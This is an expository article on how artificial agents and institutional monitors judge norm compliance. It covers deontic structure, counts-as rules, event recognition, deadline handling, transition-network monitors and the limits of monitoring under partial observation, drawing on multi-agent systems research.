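# How artificial agents judge whether others are following or breaking a norm

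## What a judgement of compliance requires

Norm monitoring means working out whether an individual is following a set of norms. A norm is a shared rule that makes an act obligatory, prohibited or permitted under stated conditions. Traffic police monitor norms, and so does anyone who notices a stranger pushing into a queue. Computer scientists took up the subject in research on multi-agent systems, where many autonomous programs, or agents, pursue their own goals in a shared environment. It has become more pressing as agents built on language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write and act through language) have started to work with one another and with people. The monitor observes an agent's behaviour and judges it to be compliance if the agent acted as an applicable norm requires, or a violation if the agent acted against one.

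Behaviour alone is rarely enough to judge compliance. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a driverless taxi exceeds the limit in a 50 km/h zone. In the first, the road is dry and empty, visibility is good, and the taxi speeds to arrive sooner. In the second, its passenger is having a medical emergency. A roadside camera would record the same thing in both cases, but the first taxi owes a fine, while the second can expect the authority to cancel its fine. The danger of the driving doesn't explain the difference, since the taxi that owes the fine was on an empty road.

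### The parts of a norm

Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of deontic logic (the logic of duties and permissions), identified in *The Analysis of Norms* a core that nearly all norms share. It consists of a character (ought, may or must not), a content (what one ought to, may or must not do) and a condition of application. Plainer names for these are modality, act and condition. The taxi's norm prohibits (modality) driving faster than 50 km/h (act) inside the zone (condition).

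An obligation to do something is equivalent to a prohibition on leaving it undone, but a monitor has to check the two differently. A taxi breaks a speed limit at an instant, and one reading proves it. Von Wright gives the example of a traveller who must report to the police within a week of entering a country. The traveller may report on any day of that week, so nobody can call them a violator until it is over. A permission cannot be violated, but permissions matter to a monitor because they make exceptions to prohibitions. If ambulances may exceed the limit, a speeding ambulance needs no further inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* adds two less familiar statuses, the omissible (what one may leave undone) and the optional (what one may do or leave undone), so an obligatory act is permissible but not optional.

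Most of the difficulty in judging compliance comes from a norm's conditions. Some conditions are implied by the act, as when an order to shut a window applies only if the window is open. Others cannot be inferred from the act, as when the order is to shut the window if it starts raining. A monitor who does not know the weather cannot tell whether a person sitting beside the open window is disobeying that order.

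An agent also has to distinguish norms from habits. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others do too. Queueing for coffee is a norm, whereas taking milk in it is only a common preference, because nobody insists that others do the same. What people do and what they think others should do usually change together, but when a community's norms are changing, people sometimes still demand a behaviour that has become less common. If most cars on a road do 60 in a 50 zone, an agent that learned only from behaviour would conclude that 60 was acceptable.

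Malle and colleagues also treat a norm's modality as a matter of degree, from 0 for prohibited through 0.5 for optional to 1 for prescribed, because people distinguish between what the community frowns upon and what it forbids. They think people probably recognise a norm's condition by adding up many features of a situation to estimate how likely it is that they are in the relevant context. They find this more plausible than the mind storing the condition as a long checklist. If they are right, the verdict depends partly on a probability estimate made before anyone looks at the act.

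Researchers disagree over whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions, which are any costs that others impose in response to a judged violation, from disapproval to exclusion. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out because a community might never have needed any to uphold a particular norm. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, includes them, defining norms as public classifications of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, call a statement a "rule" if it has an "or else" attached and a "norm" if it does not. Using "norm" for both is more convenient for monitoring, because whether an agent complied is the same question in either case. The choice of definition does affect what counts as evidence, since someone who defines norms by their sanctions will look for punishments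 and may overlook a norm that everybody follows.

A designer could try to avoid the problem of judgement by making violations impossible. Slavkovik and colleagues call such systems regimented. A taxi with its speed capped at 50 km/h would need no monitor, but it could not go faster in an emergency. They argue that constraints can fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments, and they warn against regimenting human activity merely because it has moved online, where constraining people is easier. Norms in the proper sense leave the forbidden act possible and attach a consequence to it, so they require monitoring. In *NormGym*, for example, an agent in a grid world can make an impermissible move, but then incurs a public sanction and a penalty.

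### Four inputs to a verdict

To judge the taxi, a monitor needs to know which norm was in force, what the circumstances were, what the taxi did, and whether it had a justification. An outside observer can learn much more about some of these than about others.

| Input | In the taxi case | What an observer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Norm in force | A limit of 50 km/h, and whom it binds | Visible if there is a sign; otherwise the observer must infer it |
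| Circumstances | The zone, the traffic, the passenger's condition | The road, but not the inside of the taxi |
| Act | Speed at a given place and time | Most of it, with a sensor in the right place |
| Justification | Reaching a doctor mattered more than the limit | Little, unless the taxi offers it, and then someone has to check it |

The distinction between circumstances and justification determines what goes on the record. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure in which the monitor first uses the context to determine which norms apply, then compares the act with them. Only if it finds a breach does it check whether a validated justification allows the institution to waive the sanction. The act is then classed as compliant, breached, or breached but waived. The emergency taxi falls into the last category because it is an exception, meaning a case in which breaking the letter of a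 norm is justified and should not attract a sanction (other kinds of deliberate violation call for different handling). Had the legislator written "50 km/h except in medical emergencies", the same taxi would have complied. It pays no fine either way, but the waiver keeps the breach on record, so an authority could find out how often taxis exceed the limit, whatever the reason.

Identifying the norm in force is often harder than in the taxi case, where the limit is posted. Malle and colleagues point out that communities display few of their laws on signs and may put their norms into words even more rarely. Observers mostly have to recognise what sort of situation they are in and recall which norms apply. Clues include the location, the time of day, the kind of event, and who is present and in what role.

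How closely norms are tied to situations is an empirical question. In the 2019 paper, 95% of the prescriptions stated for everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, applied to one scene only. That figure needs to be treated with care, because the paper described the research as initial and gave no sample size. A fuller study, *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), analysed answers from 119 people recruited online, each of whom saw pictures of four out of eight scenes, which included a library, a beach and a public restroom. Participants took on a stated role in each scene and had up to a minute to type what one is supposed to do there; other groups typed what one is allowed to do, or not allowed to do. The researchers merged answers with the same meaning, took the ten most common norms for each scene, and counted a norm as specific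 if it appeared in no other scene's top ten.

By that measure, 87.5% of prescriptions, 82.5% of permissions and only 48.8% of prohibitions were specific to one scene, or 72.9% overall. This still supports the claim that most norms belong to a particular scene, though the share is lower than 95% and the claim does not hold for prohibitions. That exception matters here because the speed limit is a prohibition, like much else that monitors police.

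Even the lower figures probably overstate how much norms differ between places. The scenes were far apart (a cave and a restaurant have little in common), and eight kinds of restaurant would surely have shared more norms. People may also not think of a norm even where it applies. In a second experiment, Malle and colleagues showed people norms and asked whether each one applied to a given scene. Participants accepted about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes and 68% of the borrowed prohibitions. Those rates may be somewhat high, since the researchers had left out borrowed norms that would have been absurd, such as checking out books in a restroom. The two experiments suggest that context strongly affects which norms people think of first and has a weaker effect on which norms they accept when asked. A monitor with one fixed list of rules for all places would miss most of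 what people are supposed to do in any one place, but less of what they must not do.

### Judging with a fact missing

Suppose now that the monitor knows the limit and has measured the speed, but cannot see inside the taxi. It can still estimate the probability that the taxi had no justification for speeding. In an invented example, emergencies occur on 2% of trips, and taxis speed on 90% of emergency trips and 10% of other trips.

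Out of 10,000 trips, 200 are emergencies, and the taxi speeds on 180 of them. Of the remaining 9,800 trips, 980 involve speeding. The camera thus records 1,160 speeding taxis, and the probability that any one of them is a violator without an emergency to justify it is

980 / (980 + 180) ≈ 84%.

This whole-number calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. An emergency makes speeding nine times more likely, but most speeding taxis still have no emergency on board because emergencies are rare. If emergencies made up 10% of trips, half of speeding taxis would have one on board. A monitor in a place where emergencies are common should therefore draw a different conclusion from the same speed reading.

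Next, the monitor observes that the speeding taxi is heading for a hospital. If 90% of speeding taxis with an emergency do this, and 5% of those without one, the observation is 18 times likelier in an emergency. That leaves 162 emergencies and 49 other taxis, so the probability of an unjustified violation drops to 49 / 211, or about 23%. The likely verdict has reversed, although the act and the norm have not changed. Whether 23% is low enough to let the taxi go is more a question about sanctions than about evidence, because it depends on how bad a wrongful fine is compared with a missed one.

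The result also depends on the accuracy of the factor of 18. If taxis learned that a route past the hospital spared them the fine, and 30% of the unjustified speeders began to take it, 294 of them would join the 162 genuine cases, and the probability of a violation would rise back to about 64%. An operator would also need another source for such rates, because a roadside camera cannot measure how often real emergencies occur.

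### Who needs the verdict

Institutions, which in multi-agent systems are any special agents or frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain norms, must judge compliance to decide whom to sanction. Peers may need to judge it too. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) instructs each agent to report others that violate the norms, which can lead to a ban. A newcomer has a different need because it does not yet know the norm. In NormGym, it must work out a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm from how established members behave and from the public sanctions that it or others incur, while pursuing a task of its own. If it connects a sanction with the wrong act, it will learn the wrong rule.

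Cooperation depends on these judgements wherever no central authority can enforce it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes norms as informal rules that guide a group, often through social consequences for breaking them. It calls for research into how AI can learn to recognise and follow norms because they are important to human societies. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) says that norms help coordinate behaviour and reduce conflict, and that those emerging among AI agents could bring both benefits and risks.

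Tit-for-tat is one of the norms that Dafoe and colleagues mention. It applies to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. This can sustain cooperation only if each player can tell what the other did. A player who mistakes cooperation for cheating will retaliate, the partner will retaliate in turn, and the two can go on punishing each other over a violation that never took place.

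In larger groups the observers must also agree with one another. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, drawing on a model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, argues that the central difficulty is getting ordinary members to punish at all, and to punish the same things. Once they do, compliance follows, because self-interested agents avoid whatever reliably brings a penalty. If half the onlookers would penalise the emergency taxi and the other half would not, its operator could not predict whether speeding would be penalised, and would learn very little from a sanction. The essay says agents in such a setting need normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the right behaviour and adjust their own conduct. Competence does not guarantee good conduct. The post *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* lists understanding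 norms, complying with them and sanctioning others who do not as separate properties of AI agents that bear on cooperation, and an agent could well be strong in the first and weak in the other two.

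## Matching observed events to the terms of a norm

A speed camera directly measures what a speed limit restricts, but most norms use terms that no sensor records. Auction rules refer to bids, contracts to payment and delivery, and station rules to abandoned luggage, whereas a monitor's records contain raised arms, messages and the positions of shapes in a video. Someone has to tell the monitor which records count as which acts before it can compare any act with a norm.

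### From a raised hand to a verdict

The philosopher John Searle described such links as rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Governing Governance* (2017), which applies Searle's idea to multi-agent systems, distinguishes brute facts, which hold regardless of any institution, from institutional facts, which counts-as rules create. At an auction, a raised hand is a brute fact that counts as a bid, which is an institutional fact. One institutional fact can also count as another. For example, a bid that nobody tops counts as winning, and winning may count as taking on a debt.

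Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, note that raising a hand may count as a bid at an auction, but not if the person is also scratching their head. They therefore treat counts-as rules as defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but can be overridden by other rules. In their logic, a program may conclude by default that a bid took place if an applicable rule supports that conclusion and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger rule for it. The time a program needs to draw all its conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, so processing exceptions takes little computation, although thinking of them is hard.

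*Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (2021) describes two ways designers have used counts-as rules. Some let an event count directly as a violation. Others let it count as something the norm refers to, such as when sending a message counts as a bid. The direct route needs fewer rules, but it ties every norm to particular events. If an auction house starts to accept bids by phone, a designer who defined "bid" separately can add one rule without changing the norms about bids.

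An example from Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, is a norm that obliges a buyer to bid before leaving the auction house. Suppose that a camera covers the room and a log records who goes through the door. A monitor could then reach a verdict on one visitor as follows:

1. The log shows badge 12 entering. The badge belongs to a registered buyer, so the norm binds whoever is wearing it.
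2. At 14:02 the camera records the wearer's hand going up. An auction is in progress and the hand is nowhere near the wearer's head, so the movement counts as a bid.
3. At 15:10 the log shows badge 12 leaving, which counts as the buyer's exit.
4. The bid came before the exit, so the buyer complied.

If the hand had gone to the wearer's head, it would not have counted as a bid, and the buyer would have violated the norm by leaving in the same way. A buyer who contests that verdict may accept both the norm and the recording, and object only to the rule that determines which recorded movements count as bids.

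### Building long activities out of short ones

Many norms regulate activities that last longer than a raised hand and involve several people or things. *A Logic Programming Approach to Activity Recognition* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2009) describes a program that recognises such activities from simpler events. Several of them, such as fighting and leaving an object behind, might well be prohibited in a public place, though the program does not judge whether a norm has been broken.

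The researchers used 28 surveillance videos in which actors walked about, met, fought and left things behind. For each person in each frame, the input gave a position and one of five labels: walking, running, moving on the spot, moving abruptly or standing still. The program combined the positions and labels using the Event Calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects. The definition of an activity typically states what starts and ends it, and the program assumes the activity continues in between.

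"Leaving an object" starts when something motionless appears within 30 pixels of a person who was already in view. This works because the video annotations omit objects while people are carrying them, so an object appears only when someone puts it down. The activity ends when the object disappears, which means someone has picked it up.

The program found all six fights and raised no false alarms. It found four of the five abandoned objects, missing one behind a chair. It also found all nine people who were resting or had collapsed, but wrongly included eight others, because it relied mainly on how long a person had stayed still, and people also stand still to wait for a friend or watch a fight. A monitor that used this definition to enforce a ban on sleeping in a station would flag almost as many bystanders as sleepers.

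Artikis and colleagues blamed such errors mainly on the small vocabulary of simple events. A monitor cannot distinguish activities that are identical in its input. The vocabulary had no label for leaning towards the floor, so the program could not distinguish someone who had sat down from someone who was waiting. An earlier version also lacked a label for abrupt motion and sometimes classified fights as meetings or as people walking together. Adding that label solved the problem.

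Even these results probably overstate how well the program works, because people had labelled the simple events by hand, and Artikis and colleagues chose the distances and durations by studying the same videos they tested the program on. Speed was less of an obstacle. The program recognised each activity in under a second per video, and *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (2015) presents a version that can keep up with a live stream of events.

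### Waiting for a deadline

Norms with deadlines pose a different problem, because a monitor with a complete record of events so far may still be unable to reach a verdict. Von Wright gives the example of a traveller who has a week to report to the police. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe a norm that obliges an organ allocator to assign a donated heart to a recipient within six hours of its extraction. If the allocator has not done so after four hours, the monitor needs a third verdict, "undecided", alongside compliance and violation.

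Compliance and violation can be established at different times. If the allocator assigns the heart after three hours, the monitor can confirm compliance immediately, because nothing that happens later can undo it. The monitor normally has to wait until the six hours are up to establish a violation, but could do so sooner if someone destroyed the heart and made compliance impossible. For a prohibition that covers a period, such as the speed limit during a taxi's trip, the monitor can prove a violation as soon as it occurs but can confirm compliance only when the trip ends.

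A missed deadline is also hard to detect because no sensor signals that something has not happened, so the monitor has to look for the missing act at the right moment. Checking every deadline every second would take a lot of computation in a large system, so Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose that the agents' platform provide a clock that sends a signal when a deadline passes. The monitor then needs to check only once whether the act is on record.

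They add that even an obligation without a stated deadline must allow some time for compliance. Theories of norms often treat such an obligation as due the instant it comes into force, but no real agent can react instantly. The designer must choose a reaction time that suits the domain, and an agent violates the obligation only if that time runs out before it complies.

### One monitoring design in full

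*A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* (2009) proposed a general design for monitors, which Modgil, Oren and colleagues extended in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (2015). The design suits any norm that breaks down into five parts: its type, whom it binds, what brings it into force, what it requires and what ends it. Von Wright calls what brings a norm into force its condition of application. Modgil and colleagues treat a prohibition as an obligation not to do something.

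Their test case was a contract between two invented aerospace firms. Heathhedge, which services engines, must repair an engine within seven days of receiving an order from Rolling Royce, which makes them. The norm comes into force when the order arrives. It requires that Heathhedge has repaired the engine or that the seven days are not yet up. It ends when Heathhedge repairs the engine or the time runs out. Including the remaining time in the requirement keeps the monitor from declaring a violation too early.

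The monitor tracks the norm with a transition network, a diagram of states connected by arrows. The five states are abstract (the norm as written, before it applies to any particular engine), activated, violated, not violated, and expired. Each arrow is labelled with the facts that must hold for the norm to move along it and the observer that must report each fact. A report from anyone else has no effect. An observer can be a bank, a website or a person. Observers report only whether a fact holds, and the monitor does all further reasoning.

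In the test, one minute stood for one day. At 13.00 the observer reported that Heathhedge had received an order for an engine. The monitor made a copy of the network, filled in the engine and the time, and moved the copy to "activated". It kept the original for future orders. At the next clock tick, Heathhedge still had time left, so the monitor moved the copy to "not violated".

In one scenario, Heathhedge sent a message at 13.04 saying that it had repaired the engine. The copy moved from "not violated" to "expired", so the monitor reported that Heathhedge had fulfilled its obligation. In another scenario, no message had arrived by 13.08, so the copy moved to "violated" and then to "expired". The monitor treated the lack of a report as a lack of repair, which is safe only if observers miss nothing.

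The monitor always tries the arrow from "not violated" to "violated" before the one to "expired", because both can be open at once. This happened at 13.08, when Heathhedge had not met the requirement and time was up. An obligation that expires from "not violated" counts as fulfilled, so if the monitor had tried the arrow to "expired" first, it would have counted Heathhedge's obligation as fulfilled. Until an obligation with a deadline expires, "not violated" means only that the verdict is undecided.

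An obligation to keep doing something, such as driving on the left, uses the same network but can switch back and forth between "violated" and "not violated" until the journey ends.

Another example from Modgil and colleagues shows a weakness in having only five states. A purchaser who learns that goods are in stock must either cancel the order or accept it and pay within seven days, unless the supplier goes bankrupt. They list bankruptcy among the things that end the norm, because it might happen after the norm has come into force. But if the supplier goes bankrupt on day three, the obligation expires from "not violated", and the usual rule counts it as fulfilled even though the purchaser has neither paid nor cancelled. One could tell that the obligation had lapsed only from the label on the last arrow.

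### What the parties must agree on first

The monitor's reasoning is mechanical, so its verdicts are only as reliable as the facts it accepts. Modgil and colleagues require the agents to agree beforehand on which observable facts count as fulfilling or violating each norm, and on whom they trust to report those facts.

They explain why using the example of the purchaser's finance department, which has to pay the supplier. If a message announcing payment counts as payment, the department can send the message and keep the money. If payment instead counts only once the supplier reports receiving it, the supplier can stay silent and have the department sanctioned unfairly. The parties can prevent both abuses by agreeing that money in the supplier's account counts as payment and that a third party they both trust will report it. They can also subject observers and monitors to norms of their own,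 with sanctions for false reports, though somebody then has to monitor those norms too.

Modgil and colleagues did not follow this advice in their own test, and they call their choice of observation "unwise". They counted Heathhedge's message as proof of the repair, so the firm could have avoided a sanction by lying.

The test covered four scripted scenarios: a repair on time, a late repair, a forbidden order for parts and a permitted one. The monitor reported all four as intended. But because every event was a message between programs, it reached the monitor in the same vocabulary as the norms. The test is therefore good evidence that the monitor can keep track of norms over time, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably translate raw events into their terms.

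### Which norms a monitor can check

Some norms are hard or impossible to monitor, however well a designer encodes them. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues sort norms into five classes by whether a machine could check them at all and whether it could do so at any moment, quickly and with few resources.

| Class | Example | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable directly | Users may appoint others to a register if they have full control of it | Check whenever necessary |
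| Checkable with extra resources | A buyer must bid before leaving the auction house | Keep a list of each buyer's bids |
| Checkable only at high cost | Passengers must not carry weapons onto a plane | Check at quiet times, on a schedule or at random |
| Observable, but the system cannot decide | An administrator must correct incorrect data | Pass the question to people who have the information |
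| Not directly observable | Auctioneers must not send each other secret messages | Look for observable signs of a violation |

The airport example adapts Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues' comparison with random security checks. Random checks save effort but miss some violations. Scheduled checks also save effort, but they detect some violations late.

A norm's class depends partly on the institution's equipment. Without a list of bids, the auction house would have to search the logs of every round each time a buyer left, but a single yes-or-no entry for each buyer makes the check trivial. For actions, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest an alarm that alerts the monitor when an agent starts, performs or completes an act on a watch list. In their example, the alarm goes off when an allocator starts to assign an organ. If nobody has checked that the organ is compatible with the recipient, the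 system halts the assignment, records the incident and resumes only after the check.

Better equipment does not help when the difficulty lies in the meaning of a term. For example, an administrator has a duty to correct incorrect data, but a program can read every entry in a register without being able to identify the false ones. Similarly, a police officer should not hold more private information than an investigation needs. A log can record what the officer looked up, but somebody who understands the investigation has to decide what information was needed.

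Relying on indirect signs also risks false positives, in which the monitor judges a compliant agent to be a violator. Suppose that an auction house cannot intercept secret messages and decides to treat suspiciously similar prices as evidence of them. This is another counts-as rule, and it is doubtful because honest auctioneers may arrive at similar prices.

### Why hand-written knowledge did not travel

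In all these systems, people had to supply the background knowledge by hand, and much of it was valid only in one place. Artikis and colleagues set the maximum distance between two people at 24 pixels for fighting, 25 for meeting and 34 for walking together. These thresholds depend on the camera's height and angle. The researchers also had to require a longer period of stillness near shops so that the program wouldn't classify people looking in a shop window as resting or collapsed. Another public space would have needed other special cases. *Online Event Recognition from Moving Vehicles* (2019), which used the same family of methods to manage fleets of vehicles, also relied on experts in the field to help define the activities.

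Unforeseen events were a further difficulty. The alarms of Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues work only for actions that the institution has already defined and provided instructions for monitoring. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2019) object in *Hercule* that most tools for reasoning about norms assume a relational database, which can store only events that fit a predefined format. They propose storing events as documents with no fixed format. That could preserve a record of an unforeseen event, but someone would still have to specify what the event counts as.

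The rules also became harder to maintain as exceptions accumulated. Dutch regulations on police registers require the system to log certain automated retrievals of data, and a later clause exempts some of them. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues considered merging the rule and its exemption into one formula. The merged formula runs fast, but it no longer corresponds to any one clause of the law, so it is hard to update when the law changes. They preferred to store the clauses separately and have a program merge them, but this was still work in progress. They also left out cases in which a new rule changes the meaning of a term, although these cases most affect how events are matched to norms.

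Hand-written rules work where the acts are few and the parties can agree on them in advance, as in an auction or a contract between programs. In a street or an open conversation, there are too many exceptions to list. Even at an auction, someone may raise a hand to stretch, greet a friend or swat a fly. People recognise these cases from general knowledge. Designers can now use language models to supply that knowledge, whereas older systems would have needed a rule for each case.

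## Monitors that see only part of what happens

A monitor that correctly classifies every event it records may still reach the wrong verdict because it has not recorded enough. Because cameras are expensive, traffic authorities install them only in a few critical places, and black-market sales take place where no authority can look. In both cases the monitor has a partial view, meaning that it cannot observe every act or relevant fact. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) separates two forms of this problem. The monitor may miss some events altogether, or it may detect events but be unable to tell them apart. For example, a stretch of road without a camera leaves a gap in the record, while a cheap camera might detect every car but fail to distinguish 60 mph from 70.

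### Why some errors are unavoidable

Suppose the speed limit is 60 mph and a camera can report only whether a car is going faster than 70. If one car passes at 60 and another at 70, the camera gives the same reading for both. Any verdict the monitor gives must then be the same for both drivers, so it will either accuse the one who obeyed the limit or clear the one who broke it. Better reasoning would not help, because the monitor would still have only the camera's reading. In general, if two situations look the same to a monitor and only one contains a violation, no verdict is right in both, and the monitor can avoid error only by withholding its verdict.

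Accusing drivers at random does not help either. A monitor that accused a random 30% of such drivers would wrongly accuse 30% of those doing 60 and miss 70% of those doing 70. Whatever percentage it chose, the two error rates would add up to 100%.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a more general version of this limit for systems that decide, while running, which actions are safe. Applied to norms, its theorem becomes:

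rate of false accusations + rate of missed violations + distance ≥ 1

The distance measures how different the two courses of events look to the monitor. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never look alike. The formula holds because the monitor's chance of accusing someone can differ between the two cases by no more than this distance. If a better camera reads "fast" for 80% of cars doing 70 and 30% of cars doing 60, the distance is 0.5, so the two error rates must add up to at least 50%. A monitor that accuses whenever the camera reads "fast" reaches that minimum, because it wrongly accuses 30% of the cars doing 60 and misses 20% of the cars doing 70.

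More reasoning about the same evidence cannot overcome this limit, but a designer can add sensors, change the norm so that it no longer depends on the missing facts, or use other knowledge to rule out one of the possibilities.

### Which monitors suffice for which norms

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) develops a theory of what monitors with a partial view can detect. In this theory, a run is a complete course of events, and a norm is the set of runs it allows. For each run that takes place, the monitor has a set of candidates, the runs it treats as possible. If every candidate breaks the norm, the monitor reports a violation. If every candidate complies, it reports compliance. If some comply and others do not, it reports "indifference". Waiting can settle an undecided verdict about a deadline, but not indifference, because the candidates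 are already complete runs.

An ideal monitor has only one candidate, the actual run. A correct monitor may have many, but the actual run is always among them. A noisy camera that reports things that never happened is not correct in this sense. Correctness protects the innocent: if all the candidates break the norm and the actual run is one of them, then the actual run breaks the norm too. A correct monitor is therefore sound, meaning that every violation it reports is real. It may still not be complete, which would require it to detect every real violation. A monitor that is both sound and complete is sufficient for the norm. (Bulling and colleagues call a wrongful accusation a "false negative", whereas most writers call it a false positive.)

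Their basic monitors each check one yes-or-no property of a run. These monitors are always correct and therefore sound, so they can fail only by missing things. The simplest, a state monitor, checks a property whenever some condition holds. A speed camera, for instance, can measure a car's speed only when the car is in front of it, and it cannot see whether the driver is wearing a seatbelt. A transition monitor does the same for two successive moments, and a sequence monitor does so for any fixed number.

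In their main example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. If both are waiting, the car on the right goes first, and the two must never be in the narrow stretch together. One state monitor checks whether the left car gets through before the right car does. If so, the left car must have either ignored the other's priority or shared the narrow stretch with it, so the monitor can report a violation. But if both cars enter together and leave together (the model ignores the crash), the monitor returns indifference, because it cannot distinguish this run from some lawful ones.

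Monitors can be much more powerful together than separately. Combining them means keeping only the candidates that every monitor accepts. Suppose that exactly one of two guards must be on duty, and that each guard's post has its own camera. Neither camera alone can show whether the norm is followed, because that always depends on the other post too, but the two together always can. Bulling and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and note that a single monitor for "both are on duty" would not suffice. It would detect two guards on duty but could not distinguish one guard from none.

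The narrow road works similarly. Three incomplete transition monitors are sufficient in combination. When the left car enters, each monitor checks for a different action by the right car: waiting outside, staying in the narrow stretch, or driving in. The left car's entry is a violation in all three cases and lawful only if the right car is just leaving or has already left.

A designer can always describe a sufficient monitor, since one that checks exactly what the norm requires will do. It is harder to tell whether the monitors the designer already has are sufficient. Bulling and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, both for a single monitor and for a combination, as is deciding whether any selection from a given stock of monitors would suffice. A computer can solve such problems using memory that grows only polynomially with their size, but every known method can take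 exponentially long in the worst case. These problems are as hard as checking whether a system always satisfies a formula in the logic that Bulling and colleagues use for norms, which is a standard task in software verification.

The check also requires a model of everything that could happen. A designer can write one for two cars on a narrow road, but can hardly do so for a busy street.

### Changing the norm to suit the monitor

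If the available monitors cannot adequately check a norm and better ones are too expensive, a designer can replace the norm with one that the available monitors can check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to choose the best replacement.

They use the example of a road with a 60 mph limit, where cars can do only 60, 70 or 80 and the camera can detect only whether a car is doing more than 70. Their monitor returns "true", "false" or "undefined" for whether a driver has violated the limit. A car doing 80 gets "true", and a car doing 60 or 70 gets "undefined" because the camera can't distinguish those two speeds. If the limit were 70, the monitor would never return "undefined".

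In their paper, a norm has a condition that brings it into force, an act, and a deadline that ends it. The designer builds the replacement by rewriting each part in terms of what the monitor can check, always erring toward making the norm harder to violate.

| Part of the norm | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Narrower, so it comes into force less often | Narrower, so it comes into force less often |
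| Act | Wider, so more acts count as fulfilling it | Narrower, so fewer acts count as breaking it |
| Deadline | Narrower, so fewer events count as the deadline | Wider, so the prohibition may end sooner |

A part should change no more than necessary. To narrow a part, the designer looks for the broadest description the monitor can check that still guarantees the original. If the speed limit is 60, "above 70" guarantees that a car is breaking it, but "70 or below" does not, since the car might be doing 60. To widen a part, the designer looks for the narrowest checkable description that covers every case of the original.

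Alechina and colleagues proved that the new norm is optimal. Anyone who violates it has also violated the old one, so nobody is punished unfairly. It also catches every violation that would be caught by any other norm that has this property and that the monitor can check perfectly. They require this to hold in every system that fits the known background facts, such as that a car has only one speed at a time, because a replacement designed for one system might depend on a coincidence. If every car happened to pass a certain petrol station before joining the road, a monitor could treat passing the station as joining the road, but this would fail as soon as someone built another entrance.

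Even the best replacement norm may be poor. If the camera could not measure speed at all, the optimal norm would be one that nobody could violate. The proof also takes the monitor's abilities as given, but an authority might have to choose between a few accurate cameras, which in effect prohibit speeding only near a camera, and many inaccurate ones, which prohibit it in more places but only above a higher speed. The proof does not show which option is closer to what the legislator wanted.

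Drivers doing 70 go undetected, and this loss will probably grow once drivers know about it. Alechina and colleagues point out that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. A driver who knows what goes undetected and cares only about fines would treat 70 as the limit. In another of their examples, a university requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper. It can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment, but a lecturer could pass that check by padding out a few empty remarks.

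Finding the optimal replacement can take a computer exponentially long. Alechina and colleagues showed that the problem is at least as hard as interpolation. In interpolation, one formula implies another, and the task is to find a third that is implied by the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, this third formula is sometimes exponentially longer than the original two, so just writing it down would take too long. But the designer has to solve the problem only once, before monitoring begins.

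### Working out what nobody saw

Some institutions can neither add monitors nor rewrite their norms. An online marketplace, for example, cannot change trading law to match what its logs contain. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) therefore changes neither and has the monitor infer the actions it missed from what it saw.

In their example, robots r1, r2 and r3 handle requests in six offices, labelled a to f. A robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies. Corridors connect some of the offices, and cameras cover only those between a and b, b and c, and b and f. The monitor knows that r1 starts in a, r2 in d and r3 in e. Each robot then makes two moves.

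| Robot | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | From a to b, seen | From b to c, seen |
| r2 | From d to a, unseen | From a to e, unseen |
| r3 | From e to a, unseen | From a to b, seen |

In the first round, r2 and r3 both broke the norm by moving into office a when r1 was in it. Although r1 was leaving, the norm depends on who was in the office when the move began. The only move on camera in that round was r1's, which was into an empty office, so a monitor that considered only what it saw would find no violation.

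The second round allows the monitor to work backwards:

1. A camera shows r3 leaving office a, so r3 must have been in a at the end of the first round.
2. Since r3 started in e, its first move must have been from e to a.
3. Office a was occupied at the time, because the camera saw r1 leave it in that same round.
4. So r3 broke the norm.

The monitor never sees r2. But the only corridors from office d lead to a and e, and both offices were occupied at the start, so r2 broke the norm whichever way it went. Criado and Such call r3's violation "identified", because the monitor knows which act broke the norm, and r2's violation "discovered", because the monitor knows only that some act did. Knowing that much may be enough to ban r2 or watch it more closely. If the monitor has to name an act, Criado and Such suggest applying the presumption of innocence and recording the least serious violation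 that r2 could have committed.

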